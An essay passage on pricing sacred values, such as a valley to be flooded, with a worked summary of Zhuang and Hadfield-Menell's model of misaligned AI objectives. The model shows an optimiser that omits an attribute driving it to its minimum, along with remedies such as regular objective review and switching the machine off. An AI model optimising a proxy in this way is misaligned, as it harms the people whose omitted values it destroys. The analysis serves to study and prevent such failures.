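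In 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people judge someone who weighs a life against money. Participants read about a hospital director who could either save a boy's life with an expensive operation or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They condemned the director for choosing the other needs, and they had less respect for a director who saved the boy if the decision took a long time. When the choice was between two boys' lives, they had more respect for a director who took a long time to decide. Tetlock called weighing a sacred value against money a taboo trade-off, and weighing two sacred values against each other a tragic trade-off.

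An offer of money can even increase opposition. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. About 51% said yes, but when the economists added yearly compensation to the proposal, 25% did. The money may have made the site seem more dangerous, but the economists argued that it weakened people's sense of civic duty. Either way, raising the payment until the villagers agree might not work.

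Economists reply that people put prices on such things anyway when they make decisions. By leaving the valley dry, the city would act as if each home were worth at least $75,000. If the same city refused to spend $1 million on a wall that would save 100 similar homes from a river, it would be giving up $75,000 to save each home in the valley but refusing to spend $10,000 to save each home by the river. With consistent prices, it could protect more homes for the same money.

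This is a strong argument for comparing decisions, but the implied price describes the city's choices, not the villagers' feelings. Anderson could also accept the comparison, since a city that wants to save as many homes as possible only has to compare homes with homes.

Someone who refuses money may still accept other trades. The woman who looks after the graves might turn down $10 million but move to be near a hospital that could treat her son. Her attachment would then have a limit, even though no amount of money would persuade her to leave. An economist might use the cost of the treatment to put a price on the attachment. Anderson would object that she gave up the valley for her son and would not have given it up for that sum. A planner could still use her answer by asking the villagers which purposes would justify flooding the valley, without converting those purposes into dollars.

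Surveys about AI similarly find some objections that better terms can meet and others that they can't. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which 2,357 Americans rated a sample of 940 occupations. They supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI did the job better and more cheaply. Clergy, childcare workers and therapists were among the few that remained off limits. In research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), most opponents of AI said that proof of its safety and benefits wouldn't change their view. They may be wrong about their future opinions, but a developer would misread their answers by treating them as requests for a lower price or a better product.

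### When the objective leaves attachments out

A planner that can't price an attachment might leave it out of the objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why leaving it out can be worse than using a poor estimate. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine can't increase every attribute at once.

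Suppose a region can divide 100 units of land and money between water, w, and village life, v. People's utility is

U = log₁₀ w + log₁₀ v, with w + v ≤ 100.

The machine's objective counts only water.

| Water (w) | Village life (v) | People's utility (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.40 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.95 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

At first the machine helps, because water is scarce. After the halfway point, each extra unit of water is worth less than the village life it replaces, but the machine continues as long as any village life remains, because replacing a little more of it always raises the machine's score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used this argument to prove that if the machine settles anywhere, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

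They also proved that people's utility eventually falls below any level, however low, under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result holds for any choice of included attributes, as long as the designers omit at least one. In the researchers' example of a content recommender, people care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Optimisation eventually left people worse off than at the start, whichever two of these the objective contained.

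In the model, more of one attribute always uses up resources that could have gone to another. In reality, attributes can support each other, as when a healthy village maintains the woods that keep a river clean, and the machine would have a reason to preserve the village. The model also includes only one person and a machine that never stops optimising. A planner that stopped at 50 units of water would have done some good despite its incomplete objective.

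Even a badly wrong weight can prevent the worst result. If the objective were log₁₀ w + 0.1 log₁₀ v, which gives village life a tenth of its true weight, the machine would stop at about 91 units of water and 9 of village life, for a utility of 2.92. A fixed price per unit would not prevent the worst result. With an objective of w + 0.1v, every unit moved to water gains 1 and loses 0.1, so the machine would again move everything to water. A planner that valued every home at $80,000, whether it was flooding the first village in a region or the last, would have the same weakness. A floor, one of the limits discussed earlier, needs no price. Keeping village life at 30 or above would leave people with a utility of 3.32.

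Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the machine leave every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. In the example, this would block all change because extra water can come only from the village. With more attributes, the machine could still make trades among those in its objective. This remedy is hard to apply in practice because the machine would have to avoid affecting things nobody has listed.

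The other remedy is to update the objective regularly. At each review, people choose the attributes for which one more unit of resources would add the most utility. At the start, a unit adds four times as much utility when spent on water as on village life. When each has 50 units, another unit would add the same utility to either, and people should switch the machine off. Regular updating works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it can waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the safest choice is never to run it. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best achievable outcome.

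Regular updates suit changes that people can reverse. An employer could give a few tasks to AI, ask the staff six months later which ones they missed doing, and hand those back. The city can't give the villagers their valley back after flooding it, so its planners would have to learn what the villagers value before construction starts.
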